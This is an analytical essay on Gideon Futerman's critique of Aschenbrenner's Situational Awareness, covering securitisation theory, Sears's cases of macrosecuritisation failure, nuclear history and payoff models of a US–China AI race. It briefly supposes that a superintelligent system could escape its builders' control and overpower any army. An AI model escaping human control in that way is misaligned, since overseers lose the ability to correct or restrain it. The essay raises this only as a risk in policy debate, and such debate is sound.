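# Futerman's "Against Aschenbrenner" and the claim that the AI race narrative fulfils itself

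## What did Aschenbrenner argue, and what does it mean to "securitise" AI?

"Against Aschenbrenner" is a July 2024 essay by Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It replies to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published a month earlier by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) before China does. Futerman's main complaint is that if enough influential people believe Aschenbrenner's forecast, their belief will help to produce the race it describes. He draws on securitisation theory, a branch of international relations that studies how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival.

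### The case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia in 2021, at nineteen and top of his class. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. Two months later he published 165 pages of essays on the coming decade and launched an investment fund at the same time. The essays spread far beyond the AI industry, with Ivanka Trump among those who praised them. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

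Aschenbrenner (2024) begins his argument in *Situational Awareness* with trends in AI progress, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly tripling, and better algorithms add about the same again. Together they give a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain over four years. Other improvements, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks by itself, add to this. OpenAI's models had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, which he compares to going from a preschooler to a bright high-schooler. He expected a second advance of that size by 2027, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that it would end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the work of a human expert.

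AGI would then speed up the development of its successors. AI research happens on computers, so AGI could do it, and Aschenbrenner estimates in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He thinks they could make a decade of algorithmic progress, which is five orders of magnitude at half an order of magnitude a year, in a year or less. This "intelligence explosion" requires only a tenfold speed-up from something like a millionfold increase in research effort. He grants that the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments, and he calls this the most important bottleneck. He lists many ways to use it more efficiently, but in the end his answer is that he finds it hard to believe so many brilliant researchers could not use the same chips ten times better.

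Aschenbrenner then argues, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The two sides fielded comparable numbers, but the coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects a short lead to matter this much because superintelligent engineers would get through decades of weapons development in that time. He thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would produce interceptors by the thousand. If the intelligence explosion were fast,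 he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive, so in his view coming second would put the survival of the free world at stake. His argument depends heavily on superintelligence being decisive. He says himself that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. If superintelligence were like those technologies, coming second would only be a setback.

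He then has to show that China could come first, and argues that it could outbuild the United States and steal what it could not invent. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he expected power, more than chips, to limit the largest computing clusters. Western laboratories were well ahead in algorithms, but he judged their security so poor that Chinese spies could take the key ideas or the finished model. He states openly that all this depends on the Chinese Communist Party first waking up to AGI. He concedes that it might be incompetent, or might stifle AI with regulation, and says only that he "wouldn't count on it". This condition is hard to reconcile with his introduction, where he announces that the AGI race has already begun. On the evidence of his own chapter, the racing in 2024 was mostly between American companies.

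Aschenbrenner wants America to win because he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule for ever, since robotic police would never mutiny and near-perfect lie detectors would expose every dissenter. He does not base his case on the superiority of American values. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he would rather trust institutions that let people experiment and correct their mistakes. He also wants a lead for the sake of safety, so that there is time to spare if the technology starts to go wrong.

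Futerman's criticism builds on the last step of Aschenbrenner's argument, which predicts that the government will take charge of AI development through what he calls the Project. In the chapter *The Project* he dates this to 2027 or 2028. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, not necessarily nationalisation. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He writes that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the Project will happen whether or not people want it.

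The chapter does not stick to forecasting. Aschenbrenner calls the Project the only way in a heading, and the only sane option in the text below it. Near the end he reasons that if a government project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", which is advice based on the forecast. He goes further in the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, where he offers a creed, "AGI Realism", as a third way between the "doomers", who would pause AI indefinitely, and the accelerationists, who in his view do not take AGI seriously. Its three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up", which covers the dangers of both war and losing control of the machines. Only the first could be read as a description, and securitisation theory gives reasons to doubt even that reading.

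### Security as a speech act

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, set out to explain how some dangers lead people to suspend ordinary politics, while others persist for years without that effect. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* proposed treating "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word performs an action, as making a promise does. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, the speaker moves it into a separate area of politics and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver did not assume that this was good, because calling something a security problem frames it in terms of threat and defence and gives the state the leading role.

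Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built the idea into a general framework in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They describe securitisation as the move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", a phrase quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse*. The person or body making the move, called the securitising actor, declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object. This is whatever is said to need defending, usually a state but possibly a culture or a species. The actor also demands extraordinary measures that people would refuse in normal times. One of Futerman's examples is the Covid pandemic, when governments confined whole populations to their homes.

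Securitisation works only if an audience agrees. Buzan and Wæver later defined it as a *successful* speech act, one that builds a shared understanding within a political community (quoted in Stritzel 2007). This was a change from Wæver's 1995 view that a thing is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". Aschenbrenner held no office and could not declare anything on behalf of the United States, so he barely counts as a securitising actor under the earlier definition. The later one at least allows him to attempt securitisation, though his success depends on whether people with power accept his argument.

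Futerman explains the theory with an invented case. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border, and the smoke kills an average of ten citizens of country B each year. Nobody would expect B to bomb the plant. But if A fires a missile that kills five people in B, B might well respond with an air strike on the launch site. The missile is treated as a security matter even though it kills fewer people, so the number of deaths can't be what makes something a security matter.

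The example shows that facts leave room for choice about what to treat as a threat to survival, but perhaps no more than that. A missile is evidence of A's intentions, and a second may follow the first. B would be foolish to ignore these facts, however its politicians talked. Futerman accepts that material facts make some issues easier to securitise than others, but he holds that the social process decides in the end. A reader can accept that facts leave room for choice without accepting this stronger claim. The weaker claim is enough to cast doubt on "superintelligence is a matter of national security" as a plain statement of fact.

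The theory had to be extended once more to cover threats to everybody. Wæver's 1995 essay held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that "international security" does not exist as a concept. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) asked whether their school had missed something above the level of the state. They still held that states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker on behalf of the whole world struggles to find an audience. But they added macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be defended is larger than a state. The Cold War is the standard case. Each bloc defended a whole way of life, and the effects reached places with little stake in the conflict. In *Greenland in Arctic Security*, Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad trace these effects to the Inughuit hunters of Greenland, who were forced from their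 homes by the building of the American air base at Thule.

As the Cold War shows, a macrosecuritisation can still divide the world in two, so Futerman cares about what is under threat, which is called the referent object. In national securitisation, this is the nation, and the danger is normally a rival. In humanity macrosecuritisation, it is all of humanity, and the danger can be the technology. Someone who fears superintelligence may speak in either way, but fear of a rival makes it seem natural to race, while fear of an uncontrollable machine makes it seem natural not to build it. Aschenbrenner's essays contain both fears, but their most emphatic sentence on the subject is that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

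### Futerman's charge

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result. Merton wrote that such a prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in a new way that makes it true. A wrong forecast of rain doesn't change the weather, so a dry day exposes the error. But once the bank has closed, whoever started the rumour can cite the closure as proof that they were right.

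Merton's definition is stricter than Futerman needs. It requires the belief to be false at the start, and a race for superintelligence may well have been partly under way in 2024, or likely to come in any case. Futerman calls Aschenbrenner's narrative "performative", meaning that presenting the world as a contest for national survival makes that dangerous world more likely. This allows the race to have other causes too. It also makes the charge harder to test, since a government project in 2027 would fit both Aschenbrenner's forecast and Futerman's warning. To tell them apart, one would have to know what officials and companies would have done if nobody had told them they were in a race.

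Futerman published the essay on 15 July 2024 on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum and on LessWrong, two sites that host debate about AI risk. He wanted to publish it quickly, and he warns that some of its ideas are "a little crudely expressed", especially the summary of securitisation theory, for which he refers readers to the 1998 book. He argues that *Situational Awareness* promotes national securitisation while claiming only to describe what is coming, and that the Project would probably never happen without such securitisation. He also draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears's research into how great powers handled earlier threats to all of humanity to argue that framing a danger this way has usually left everyone less safe.

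## How could describing a race help to cause one?

Futerman never sets out in one place how a series of essays could bring about an arms race, but most of the steps are somewhere in *Against Aschenbrenner*. In order, they are:

1. Experts whom officials trust name China as a threat to the nation's survival. Futerman states this, and spends much of his essay on it.
2. American officials accept the warning. He treats this as a condition, writing that the narrative does its harm "if it gains acceptance".
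3. Since survival outranks ordinary concerns, the Project becomes legitimate and public money follows. Futerman states this too.
4. China sees the Project and starts or speeds up its own. Futerman imagines a world in which both countries have Projects, but he doesn't explain how American rhetoric would produce a Chinese one. His argument needs this step, so a sympathetic reader has to add it.
5. The two governments lose the trust they would need to agree on limits, and slower safety work gives way to speed. He states both.
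6. Everyone can now see a race, so Aschenbrenner's forecast looks correct. Futerman does not spell this out, though he told a critic that Aschenbrenner's ideas "may well become a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Futerman thinks the narrative could even change when AGI arrives. If AGI costs ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner estimates, only a huge government programme could pay for it, and a government would spend that much only on something it considered vital. Without securitisation, AGI might be much further off, so Aschenbrenner would be shortening the time everyone has before it arrives. This argument holds only if private money runs out before AGI is reached. If companies can afford to reach AGI by themselves, it will arrive at much the same speed even if officials ignore everything said about China.

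The argument is weakest on China's response. Chinese officials would need their own reasons to treat AI as a matter of survival, and they would probably react more to budgets and closed laboratories than to an essay series. Futerman partly avoids this problem by arguing that once a state believes AI supremacy is essential to its survival, a race "will be on even if there is no real competitor". The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, continued after the Nazi bomb project had failed, and Cold War Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. This is enough to explain why the United States might abandon its own caution, but not why the two countries could not agree on limits, which takes distrust on both sides.

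The claim about safety has better support. Much of AI safety researchers' work so far has been on technical standards, tests of what a model can do, legal duties, and policies under which companies promise to hold back until they have suitable safeguards. All of these belong to ordinary politics and can be pursued without declaring an emergency. Futerman expects officials who believe the nation must lead or fall to see such work as a distraction and to make decisions in private, where fewer people can object. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Charlie Harrison, who commented on Futerman's essay, thinks this has a precedent in the securitisation of the internet after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he believes held back privacy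 law in the United States. If he is right, security concerns can hold back regulation long before a government takes over any laboratory.

It is less clear that the harm comes from putting the *nation* first. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that declaring humanity to be under threat could also erode normal politics, and could end up as the practices of "a global security elite". They think the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", for example, leads towards surveillance of the whole planet. Futerman expects humanity macrosecuritisation to close off far fewer options than national securitisation, but leaves the argument for another time.

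### Counting words

Aschenbrenner's text is public, so anyone can check how he presents the danger. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in it and 6 of "humanity". He found that only 1 of the 7 uses of "existential" clearly referred to the risk AI poses to humanity, while 3 referred to an "existential race" with China.

These numbers show what Aschenbrenner dwells on, but they are a crude guide to what he wants to protect. A search for "humanity" misses every passage that describes a danger to everyone in other words. In the opening lines of one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he asks whether we will "manage to avoid self-destruction along the way", which adds nothing to the count for "humanity". Word counts also don't distinguish approval from criticism. Futerman's own essay uses "national securitisation" dozens of times while arguing against it.

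Futerman's quotations from Aschenbrenner are better evidence. Aschenbrenner writes that the scenario that most keeps him awake is "China, or another adversary" stealing an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. Here he fears the thief more than the explosion. Futerman grants that Aschenbrenner may sincerely want to protect the whole world through the free world. He calls this "inclusive universalism", a belief that, like communism or Christianity, aims to improve life for everybody. But he argues that in practice it looks much the same as putting the nation first, as it did in the Cold War.

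So Futerman is right about the framing, but counting Aschenbrenner's words can't show whether it changes minds. One forum commenter reported under Futerman's essay that *Situational Awareness* had moved him strongly towards national security as the most likely route to a good outcome, and that Futerman had left him "a little chastened". The argument, however, depends on the framing persuading officials.

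### Sears's ten cases

Futerman's reason for thinking this framing dangerous comes from Nathan Sears's research. Sears defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*), though Futerman dates it to 2023. Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, before he could turn the thesis into a book.

The thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, examines why states so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. Sears argues that humanity macrosecuritisation and national securitisation compete for the great powers' attention. When the national narrative prevails, the great powers fear their rivals more than the threat itself and do not reach the consensus needed for a sufficient response.

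He applies this to ten cases. Futerman counts four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet), the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The others are the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

Sears defines macrosecuritisation failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity's existence and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but "fails to catalyze a response by states that is sufficient" to deal with it. Futerman relied on this definition when he wrote that if national framing leads to macrosecuritisation failure, then "definitionally it is dangerous". A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the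 world by definition, and Futerman conceded that the passage was "poor writing from me". The definition guarantees that a failure leaves people in danger, because Sears counts only such outcomes as failures. But it can't show that national framing *causes* failure, and Futerman agreed that this is the point to argue about. He also admitted that the definition is "quite slippery", since states might still take effective action after a warning that had little effect.

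The evidence for the causal claim therefore has to come from the cases, and Sears studied only three in detail: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 on. The AI case was still under way, so he had only two finished cases, the failure to control atomic energy and the success of the convention. Even that success is doubtful. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asks in his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the convention should count, given that the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history.

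Belfield proposes another success, the great powers' limits on ballistic missile defences. This supports Sears's view that rivals can agree, but it is awkward for Futerman because national security reasoning led to the restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each could still retaliate after an attack.

The full set of ten cases provides less evidence than its size suggests, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, leaving six separate subjects. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with hard problems inviting national framing. The ozone treaty required governments to replace some chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. International control of atomic energy would have required the United States to give up the most powerful weapon in the world, and the Soviet Union to give up building one. Given that difference,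 it would be easy to guess which effort would succeed without knowing how anyone framed either issue.

Sears's theory allows for this worry. He argues that which narrative wins depends on three conditions: how stable the distribution of power is, how strong the domestic groups behind each narrative are and what they stand to gain, and what leaders believe about threats. An essayist can't change the distribution of power but might change what leaders believe, and Futerman's argument needs that change in belief to make a large difference.

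Climate change fits the pattern poorly. Futerman himself blames the well-funded "merchants of doubt" who disputed the science, along with the long time horizon and the lack of a simple solution. The merchants of doubt denied that there was an emergency, so they had no need to argue that the nation came before humanity. Other scholars explain such failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, looked at nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats, which suggests that they come to treat them as permanent. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that states' need for a stable sense of identity makes nuclear powers unwilling to disarm. Neither explanation rules out Sears's, but both make it harder to blame national framing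 for every failure on the list.

### How the bomb came to stay

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham builds on Sears's work to explain why states adopted the atomic bomb and have kept it. He points to two features of the weapon.

When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, and some wanted a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had built alliances and institutions around the bomb that made it very hard to remove. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people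 know least about what it will do.

The bomb also seems to make major wars rarer, but far more destructive if they do break out. The chance of disaster in any one year may look small, so each government can leave the problem to the next. Rendall had already argued in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nobody acts, and that every generation may still fail to act. The people alive today get most of the benefit, while other countries and later generations bear most of the expected harm.

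Rendall thinks the same is "possibly" true of AI. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development. Companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If the risk of the next step always looks fairly low, companies will always be tempted to take it.

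This account strengthens Futerman's case in one respect, because it gives a reason to worry about how people describe a technology in its first years. If officials decide early that AI is a weapon in a national contest, companies, budgets and military plans will develop around that view. Aschenbrenner hopes to use an American lead to buy time for safety, and Futerman makes the related point that the country would have to securitise AI to win that lead and then undo the securitisation to use it.

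But Rendall's history also suggests that words were only part of the cause. Governments kept the bomb because they believed it prevented wars, a benefit that would have appealed to them however anyone had described the weapon. Different rhetoric would probably not have persuaded Stalin, for example, to give it up.

### Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller

Futerman thinks an essay by Aschenbrenner, whom he describes as "essentially a 23 year old with an investment firm", is worth worrying about because communities of experts have often influenced what governments regard as a threat. Scientists, for example, had some success in warning the world about the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change. He thinks AI safety researchers are better placed than most. In 2024 one of them ran RAND, a research institute with close ties to the American military, and another worked at the government's AI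 Safety Institute. They have more money and time than the atomic scientists, who began campaigning for restraint only after the Manhattan Project, when they had lost much of their influence. AI companies have also publicly acknowledged that their products might endanger humanity, so they would find it harder than oil companies did to deny the danger later.

Aschenbrenner evidently agrees that experts matter, since he compares his own circle to "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". The three physicists are strange role models. Leo Szilard drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the American one. Both later tried to bring the weapon under control, and Futerman notes that both failed and suffered from guilt. Edward Teller instead pressed for bombs so destructive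 that, by Futerman's account, Congress blocked them. In the 1980s, during the debate over the missile shield known as "Star Wars", he helped persuade American officials of Soviet capabilities that did not exist.

Szilard's letter matches Futerman's mechanism more closely than anything Futerman says about it. A credible expert named a rival, the government accepted the warning, and a vast secret programme followed and outlived the threat that had justified it. The match is imperfect because Germany did have a bomb project and Szilard had good reason to fear it, so his warning was not a false rumour like the one that ruins Merton's bank.

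Futerman also takes more hope from the history than it supports. The physicists could help to start a nuclear programme, but they could not restrain it once it existed. He concedes that national framing of superintelligence may be easier to promote than the alternative, and he quotes an unnamed scholar as saying that Aschenbrenner had to choose between a large impact and a positive one, and chose the large one. If that is true, experts may have real power to hasten a race but very little to prevent one. That would make Aschenbrenner's essays more dangerous and Futerman's preferred strategy less likely to work. Futerman is not certain that the essays had much reach, however, and points out that The Economist published an article about "situational awareness" without naming Aschenbrenner.

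### If the race would come anyway

Harrison raised the most direct objection to the mechanism. He did not think Futerman had justified the claim that the social process ultimately decides what counts as a security matter. He suggested that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric or more. A government that sees a technology win battles or double its growth rate will want more of it even without Aschenbrenner's arguments.

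*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) helps to show when each side is likely to be right. On its account, securitisation is easier where people have no direct experience of a system that might contradict an abstract claim about its dangers. Security agencies can add to the effect by classifying information and deciding who may take part. But as AI gets closer to giving a decisive military advantage, the technology confirms the security framing, regardless of what anyone has said. Rhetoric should therefore matter most while the capability is still a forecast. Nobody had seen a superintelligence in 2024, so officials who wanted to know whether one was coming had to rely on what other people told them. Harrison's point grows stronger as evidence of the capability accumulates, but Futerman could reply that by then the early framing will already have shaped budgets and institutions.

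Commenters under the essay disagreed about whether any of this bears on the truth of what Aschenbrenner wrote. One of them, jacobjacob, agreed with much of his analysis of AI progress and was making plans based on it, but disliked his presentation, in which a small circle of brilliant people understands what is coming, its members bought the right shares early, and the outcome is "inevitable". Because of this and a burst of launch-day praise that he thought people had coordinated in advance, the text felt to him "deliberately written to meme a narrative into existence". Joseph Miller replied that nearly all of these are empirical claims, that critics should explain why if they are wrong, and that there is nothing improper about saying them if they are true. A reader made a similar complaint about *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*, a separate post that also criticised Aschenbrenner's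 essays as nationalistic, and wanted its author to engage with the claims themselves.

In answer, jacobjacob imagined someone asking a financial firm why its exchange and its trading desk work so closely together, apparently with the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX in mind. The firm replies that its engineers are brilliant, that its staff will become millionaires, and that the market is bound to rise. All of that might be true, but it discourages the question instead of answering it. Calling the Project "inevitable" discourages questions in the same way, even though the outcome depends partly on whether officials believe the forecast. Miller's point still holds for everything that doesn't depend on belief, such as how fast AI improves or how well American laboratories guard their secrets. To dispute Aschenbrenner's claims about those subjects, a critic has to show that he got the facts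 wrong.

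## Would restraint be more dangerous than racing?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful". He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. Each would be tempted to cheat, and would worry that the other was about to. He uses "breakout" for a country that has promised restraint suddenly racing ahead, perhaps through a secret crash programme, and he thinks this is too easy for an agreement to last while the race is close.

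Aschenbrenner makes the argument best in a footnote about nuclear weapons. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could have escaped retaliation by rushing to build more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a country could gain it by cheating only a little.

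Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years. If the lead were only two months, he expects that the country would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for instance by pausing for six months to make sure that the new systems were under control. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. Aschenbrenner says this is how the United States handled nuclear weapons, but the precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the nonproliferation regime was mainly a bargain with countries that had no bomb and came too late to stop the Soviet Union or China from building one.

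### Clare's objection

Two days after Futerman published his essay, Stephen Clare commented under it that Futerman had treated the choice as one between two narratives "without considering incentives". Clare quoted the passage on treaties. If Aschenbrenner is right that a pause would be unstable, describing AI differently won't make the pause stable, so a critic has to show that his model of the situation is wrong.

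Futerman admitted that he had missed that paragraph, but he still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed treaties too quickly. In his view, the instability follows only from a particular theory of how states behave, and states that mainly want to be safe might well keep to an agreement. He conceded that his argument would not convince someone who firmly believed that cooperation is very difficult, that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend) is fairly easy, and that an American lead offers the best future. Aschenbrenner more or less holds these beliefs, so the essay was unlikely to persuade him.

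Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was "far too dismissive of international cooperation", but he wanted a comparison of the dangers on both sides. An attempt at cooperation might break down, let the technology spread, or help authoritarian governments to last. Another commenter, Seth Herd, agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives and was therefore wrong to call his conclusion inevitable. But Herd, though very unsure, still thought him "more likely correct about the best course of action". This is a fair response to "Against Aschenbrenner", because Aschenbrenner could have ignored the alternatives and still picked the best option.

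### Could America spend its lead?

Futerman discusses incentives mostly near the end of his essay, where he doubts that a country could use its lead in the way Aschenbrenner hopes. Officials would have to know that they were ahead and feel safe enough to slow down. The United States was ahead during the "missile gap" scare and after the German bomb project failed, but it didn't slow down either time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that officials would probably find a lead in AI even harder to recognise, since AI can't be counted like planes or missiles.

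Futerman also thinks that Aschenbrenner underrates the risk of war. If superintelligence could destroy a country's nuclear forces, as Aschenbrenner claims, that country would have a reason to attack before its rival built it. The United States could rule this out only by building superintelligence before anyone noticed it was close, which is unlikely for a project of that size. Aschenbrenner himself writes that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He hopes his proposed deal with China would prevent a last-ditch attack, but he would offer it only once America was clearly winning, when China would have the most reason to strike.

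Futerman's historical example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop trying to build one until the Americans gave theirs up. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so neither the United States nor China would have to surrender it, and neither can be sure of winning a race. Futerman thinks both might prefer to keep the present balance of power. If he is right about why the plan failed, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal too late, because on the eve of an American victory China would be in the position that Stalin was in. Futerman adds that drafting and negotiating the plan took only a year, but this is not very reassuring because the negotiations failed.

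### The Manhattan Trap

Five months after the essay, Futerman made a more careful case with Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions for the sake of argument. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race for these reasons has better reasons not to.

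In his essay, Futerman followed Sears in wanting humanity to replace the nation as the thing to be defended. He and Katzke now write that cooperation "does not depend on states taking the perspective of humanity", because a government that cares only about itself should also want to avoid a race. This is a much better reply to Clare, and it also weakens the earlier claim that national security reasoning shuts out restraint.

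The danger they discuss first is war. A rival might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence means. But then the United States has nobody to race against.
- The United States keeps its project secret. They think this is unlikely, because construction, energy use and supply chains would give it away.
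- China thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and there is no safety margin to spend.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Their answer to the first possibility is too quick. A government might hurry while its rival is unaware, so that it is far ahead when the rival notices, which is close to what Aschenbrenner recommends. Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that China would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, a strike might not destroy the programme, and a government seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They mention the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International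 Security* (2025), who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's intelligence explosion under way. An attack is therefore most likely if Aschenbrenner is right about how fast and how decisive superintelligence would be.

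The other dangers Katzke and Futerman describe would remain even if nobody attacked. The country might lose control of its own system, which by assumption could overpower any army. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely, because AI would have to improve faster than rivals could respond, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the country did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, making a coup much easier. A fast and secret project would give the public little chance to prevent this. This objection should worry Aschenbrenner more than most, because he wants America to win so that democracy survives.

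### Working the game

Two governments might both dislike a race and end up in one anyway. This happens in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

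They illustrate this with a small table of payoffs. It describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair, which reverses the usual order. (Read in the usual way, holding back is always the better choice, and there is no dilemma.) With the order reversed, each country's own payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
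| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is more than 1/9. A country that thinks there is only a 12% chance its rival will hold back should therefore still hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be "far from perfect".

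If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12, racing is worth 12*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 11*p*, which is more than the 10*p* from restraint whatever *p* is. Even a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would race. Aschenbrenner's "breakout" argument implies this prisoner's dilemma, since he thinks a country that cheats alone wins everything. We can't tell from these numbers whether he or Katzke and Futerman are right, because Katzke and Futerman stipulated the payoffs and nobody has measured them. Their three dangers are reasons to think that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, but they don't show how much less.

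How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back also depends on the payoff for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman say that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet their table puts it only one point below a mutual race. If that payoff were −100 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally ruinous, so it builds. Given that 10% risk, it should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will hold back too. Adding the risks of war and a coup would lower that threshold, but verification might still have to be far better than the table suggests.

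A RAND model helps show what the disagreement depends on. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, *x*, of coming first.

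Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the cautious country has a one-in-four chance of coming first. The gain is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. If *c* is 10, both countries race. If *c* is 25, they can hold back, but only if each is at least 80% sure that the other will too (20 divided by 25). If *c* is 200, 10% is enough. So despite its title, the RAND report is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's view.

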